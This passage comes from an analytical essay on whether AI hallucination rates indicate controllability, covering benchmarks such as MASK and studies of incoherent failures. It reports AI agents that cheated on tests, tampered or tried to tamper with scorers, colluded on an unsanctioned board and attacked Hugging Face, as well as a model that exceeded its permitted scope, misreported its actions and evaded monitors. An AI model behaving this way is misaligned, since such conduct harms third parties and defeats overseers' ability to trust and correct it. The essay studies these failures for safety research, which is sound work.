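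*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on answers that satisfy evaluators of different quality, then asking it for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Researchers can test this by leaving their best evaluators out of training and using them to check the model's answers. They can't run this check on questions that none of their evaluators can judge.

### Claims that testers can still grade

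Testers can still measure errors if something other than a grader's opinion settles the answer. A computer can check a formal proof, and a chess program wins or loses its games. Testers can run code, although Wen and colleagues' results suggest that a few simple tests aren't enough. In simulated worlds such as those of *HalluWorld*, the testers know the truth because they set it, but a low error rate there may not carry over to real questions. A person who knows less than the model can also check whether a source supports a claim, though the source may be wrong.

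Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Like any forecasts, these can be graded for accuracy once the outcomes are known. They should be graded on calibration, because a 70% forecast isn't false just because the event doesn't happen.

Some answers can be checked, but only with a lot of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading test, people without a time limit had already agreed on the answers that hurried graders often got wrong. But if a panel of experts needs a day to check each claim, it would need 300 days per model to check the 300 error-free answers required to show that a rate is below about 1%, and the experts would have to recognise every error.

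For other claims, such as why an ancient society with no written records collapsed, there may never be a later outcome or an expert that can settle the matter. Testers can count how often a model contradicts itself on such questions, which gives a minimum error rate but no useful maximum.

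## Does a hallucination rate say anything about whether a system can be controlled?

Controllability is the degree to which people can reliably make a system do what they intend, keep it within what they permit, and stop or correct it. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to free up disk space by deleting old files from one folder. A mistaken agent deletes the only copy of last year's accounts because it misidentifies them as duplicates. A disobedient agent identifies every file correctly but also clears out a colleague's folder without permission, because that frees more space. A test of how accurately each agent identifies the files would reveal the mistaken agent's error, but the disobedient agent would get a perfect score.

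Even so, hallucination often comes up in arguments about control. Some people take it as a sign that developers can't make their models do what they want. Others see it as a gap in knowledge that better models and better scoring will narrow. Still others hold that truthfulness, honesty and obedience are separate properties that each need their own test.

### The argument from chatbots that make things up

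In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, critics began citing hallucination as a sign that developers could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI had put great effort into training the chatbot on human ratings, yet it still invented answers, and users soon got it to break its rules. The critics concluded that a leading developer couldn't control its own product, and that relying on the same training would be reckless once a single failure could be disastrous. They also pointed out that the training had competing aims. If raters punish unhelpful answers, a model may invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

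Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had already trained a story-writing model to avoid violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of errors to halve its failure rate. If every further 6,000 examples halved it again, a total of 60,000 would cut the rate to about a thousandth of its original level, which would be excellent for a chatbot but still not zero.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes a similar case about much stronger systems in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. It quotes a 2023 statement by Leike and Sutskever of OpenAI that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". This argument is about supervision, so it would hold even if models never hallucinated. Its best support so far is Wen and colleagues' finding that training models on a signal that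 imitates human approval made their wrong answers more persuasive.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He thinks the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate where human survival is at stake. His standard is demanding because small risks add up over time. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one within a century. A hallucination rate is weak evidence for or against his claim, because almost everyone already expects some hallucinations, and even a system that produced none on a finite test might not be fully controlled.

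Developers can greatly reduce hallucination if they accept fewer correct answers. This weakens the argument that hallucination shows systems can't be controlled, because that argument assumes developers have tried to stop it and failed. MiniCPM5-1B rarely hallucinates because it declines to answer nearly every question, and Gemini 4 Argon has a low rate while answering about half the AA-Omniscience questions correctly. A high rate may therefore reflect a developer's decision to let a model guess. Developers can't yet remove the false answers and keep all the right ones. That is a real limit, but it comes at least partly from what the model knows.

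We can also ask how much the observation should change anyone's mind. Let $U$ mean that people can't control a system, $C$ that they can, and $h$ that it hallucinates. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid h)}{P(C \mid h)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(h \mid U)}{P(h \mid C)}$$

Suppose someone puts the chance that a system is uncontrollable at 20%, and expects 99% of uncontrollable systems and 90% of controllable ones to hallucinate. Learning that the system hallucinates raises that chance to about 22%. The evidence is weak because nearly every language model hallucinates. A *rate* could be more informative, but only if uncontrollable systems tend to have different rates from controllable ones, which would need separate evidence.

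### The argument that it is only a gap in knowledge

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI give the best-developed account of hallucination as an ordinary statistical error, which they trace to missing facts and to tests that reward guessing. Their account concerns factual errors, so the claim that hallucination is weak evidence of danger is an inference from it. The inference is reasonable for errors caused by missing facts, since a model that gets someone's birthday wrong because it lacks the information isn't resisting control.

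But the incentive half of the explanation is less reassuring. If it is right, developers wanted truthful models but scored them on the number of right answers, so successful training produced models that bluff. An agent that earns points only for finished tasks has a similar incentive to overstep its limits when a task is hard. Hallucination and overreach may therefore share a cause, even if no one can infer how often one occurs from how often the other does.

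The incentive could well be stronger for agents. A quiz with an answer key catches every wrong answer, whereas a breach of limits may go unnoticed. Say that finishing a task earns 1 point, stopping to ask earns 0, and overstepping finishes the task with probability $s$ but costs $k$ points if someone detects it, which happens with probability $d$. Overstepping pays on average whenever

$$s - dk > 0$$

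If $s = 0.5$ and the chance of detection is one in ten, stopping to ask is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 5 points.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending another person to accept it. A model's belief, for this purpose, is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. Whether models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, but the test only needs this working definition.

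The benchmark has 1,500 examples written with human contributors, 500 of which the researchers keep private. Each one concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The test works as follows:

1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to state something false. For instance, it may have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
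2. Separately, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts there are two more questions about related details.
3. A second language model works out which version of the fact each response asserts. Software then compares the statement with the belief, and the belief with the truth.

The Ebola question shows why an answer key can't do this job. The right year is 2019.

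| Answers to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Under MASK | Graded against the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 | Accurate and honest | Right |
| 2019 | 2021 | Accurate, but a lie | Wrong |
| 2021 | 2021 | Inaccurate, but honest | Wrong |
| 2021 | 2019 | Inaccurate, and a lie | Right |
| A different year each time | 2021 | No belief, so not a lie | Wrong |

Three quite different failures are all marked wrong when answers are graded against a key, and a lie that happens to be true is marked correct. The last row is the case of Adam Kalai's birthday, where DeepSeek-V3 had no stable answer to contradict.

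Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. No model was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question. Ren and colleagues checked the automatic labels by hand on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also asked GPT-4o about its earlier statements in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, and its admissions matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Labeling errors of that size could easily change the order of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Grok.

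The most relevant result here is that, across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, to lie more (compute and honesty had a correlation of −0.60).

Part of that negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model can only lie about something if it has a consistent belief about it, and larger models have more such beliefs. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 40% of the examples and contradicts half of those beliefs, while a large one has a consistent belief on 90% and contradicts 40% of them. The large model contradicts its beliefs less often, but it lies on 36% of all examples, compared with 20% for the small one. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem elsewhere in the paper by calculating rates over only the examples where the model has a consistent belief. The safer reading is that scale raised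 accuracy without making models more honest.

MASK is also hard to use as a test of control because some of its prompts tell the model to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists its six kinds of pressure prompt. In one, the instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Another asks it outright for disinformation. A model that lies in these cases is doing what the person writing the instructions wants, though its developer may in some sense have lost control of it. Some of the apparent dishonesty of larger models could therefore be greater obedience. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2% and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8%, but both models still lied often.

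MASK supports the view that accuracy and honesty are different properties. It doesn't measure controllability either, and a developer would have to decide whose instructions the model should follow before treating its score as if it did.

### Erratic failures and systematic ones

A system that fails at random is a different problem for its operators from one that reliably pursues the wrong end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure more capable models will show. They give a fixed model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

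$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the target, and variance is how much single runs scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over many tasks:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

In the simplest case, each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the model fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$.

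| Runs that fail | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The top row shows a consistent error. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and they report that other versions gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. This was not only because harder tasks take longer, since the pattern also appeared within individual questions. When they split the runs on each question at the median length, the longer runs were clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

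Model size had no single effect on how consistent the errors were. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy MMLU questions and more erratically on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

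This need not contradict Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. He compared the same models with reasoning on and off, whereas the strongest results here compare longer runs with shorter ones. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That fits Althoubi's result fairly well.

They conclude that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, averaging answers over repeated runs should help. Averaging $E$ runs divides the variance by $E$, which they confirmed for o4-mini with up to 32 runs. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

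The measure doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the table shows that any failure looks erratic if it is rare enough. An agent that forms a careful plan to exceed its permissions in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%. Its behaviour varies between runs, but it may be thoroughly coherent within the run where it forms the plan. This objection doesn't apply to the comparison of longer and shorter runs, since both failed about equally often, but it does apply to the forecast about goals.

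Hägele and colleagues also limit the forecast themselves, because they believe their tasks had well-specified targets. When developers train a model on a poor stand-in for what they want, the gap between the two becomes a bias that greater capability doesn't remove, and Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias would come to dominate. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of fault for guessing.

### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

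In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). The agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings.

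The agents' written reasoning suggests that both a false belief and a goal caused this. The most common reason they gave for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They had already found a general way to obtain the answers, but they mistakenly thought the scorer would fail them if it was clear they had cheated. They got this idea from a paper about the test, so it seems closer to a wrong inference than to an invented fact.

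Correcting the agents' false belief would probably have changed what they did next. They would have had less reason to study the scorer, and perhaps no reason to attack another company. But they would still have submitted answers obtained by cheating, because their goal of getting a passing score didn't depend on the false belief. A lower hallucination rate would have addressed the belief but not the goal that led them to break the rules.

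In the incident, hundreds of agents worked in the same direction for days, which doesn't fit an erratic accident well. It doesn't look like a plot against people either, since Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) had found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to finish them. METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

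These findings cover only part of what happened. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although agents had begun using such message boards in May. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The transcripts show the reasons that agents wrote down, but not how training produced them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated to find out how training produced those reasons.

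Safety tests distinguish more clearly between not knowing a limit and not obeying it. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it judged the action harmless.

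Astra made fewer factual errors than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, while simulated attacks were more than four times as common with Astra in AISI's tests. AISI ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and two models can't establish a general relationship. But these results show that a model that hallucinates less doesn't necessarily keep to its limits better.

The next version had a similar problem. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed at the end of September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short in staying within scope and authorisation and in how it reported its actions to users, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model also did worse than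 its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not identify, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within scope. Developers face a similar trade-off when deciding how readily a model should answer factual questions. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the overreach, so it is too early to say that persistence was responsible.

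Hallucination matters for control when an agent gives a false account of its own work, because people can correct an agent only if they know what it did. A general hallucination rate from trivia questions would hardly reflect such false accounts. A separate rate for claims about the agent's own actions and permissions would be much more useful, and testers could check those claims against activity logs the agent couldn't alter.

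### When a measured rate carries over

A hallucination rate can predict how often a system will exceed its limits only if both failures have the same cause. Missing knowledge could cause both, for instance if an agent misremembers which folder it may use. But if the agent knows the limit and crosses it to finish the job, a test of facts doesn't measure that behavior. Bad scoring may cause both guessing and overreach, but a developer could fix the scoring of factual questions without changing the scoring of agents' tasks.

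The situations must also be alike. A model answering short factual questions has no tools, no obstacles and no reason to continue after it has answered. METR's findings concern hard tasks, and one agent in the July incident started cheating after deciding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. A test with only tasks that an agent can finish honestly would not have revealed this.

Someone has to be able to grade the outcome, and the previous section showed that people often can't do this for claims beyond human knowledge. It can be easier to check whether an agent stayed within its permissions than whether its claims are true, since people may be able to tell from a log that it entered a forbidden system even if nobody understands its work there. Checking permissions is harder when the instructions are vague, or when thousands of agents produce more text than people can read.

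A model must also behave the same way under test as in use. Let $w$ be the share of tests that it recognises as tests, $r_k$ its failure rate on those, and $r_u$ its rate when it recognises nothing. The measured rate is then

$$r_{\text{test}} = w\,r_k + (1-w)\,r_u$$

If a model recognises 80% of the tests, behaves perfectly in them, and fails 10% of the time otherwise, testers will measure a 2% failure rate. Testers can also overestimate the rate. A model that treats simulated targets as harmless might attack them in 30% of recognised tests but only 5% of other cases. If it also recognised 80% of the tests, testers would measure 25%. According to Eastern Eye, AISI cautioned that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of Astra's behaviour. This possible effect has not been measured, and its direction is unknown. Recognising a test is less of a problem for measuring knowledge,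 because it can make a model more careful about guessing but doesn't give it the answer.

Rare, severe failures need a great many trials. By the rule given earlier, showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and each may take an agent hours. The runs also have to be independent. If $n$ agents share what they learn, and the correlation between any two of their outcomes is $\rho$, they carry as much information as

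$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.5 (again an invented figure), that is about two. The July incident is therefore closer to one event than to 700, and its counts don't form a rate without the number of agents that kept to their limits.

A simple rate also weights every failure equally. A thousand wrong birthdays may do less harm than one deleted hospital database, so forecasting harm requires multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by its severity. The most severe kinds have the least data.

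The statistical methods used to measure hallucination transfer to tests of control much better than the hallucination rates do. Confidence intervals, clearly stated denominators and corrections for a fallible grader work for any outcome that testers can mark as a pass or a fail. AISI's 29.2%, for example, would have a margin of about nine percentage points either way if it came from 100 independent runs, and about three if it came from 1,000. Repeated runs can also show whether an agent crosses a limit every time or only occasionally. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% describes its answers to one set of factual questions and doesn't measure how often it would exceed its permissions.

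Even the methods need care when the system can respond to them. A developer could use the conformal approach to set a threshold on a monitor's risk score, above which an agent must stop and ask. The threshold would be based on graded actions, but an agent that searches for actions the monitor rates as safe produces new ones unlike those. Questions in a hallucination test don't adapt to the threshold in this way. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them.
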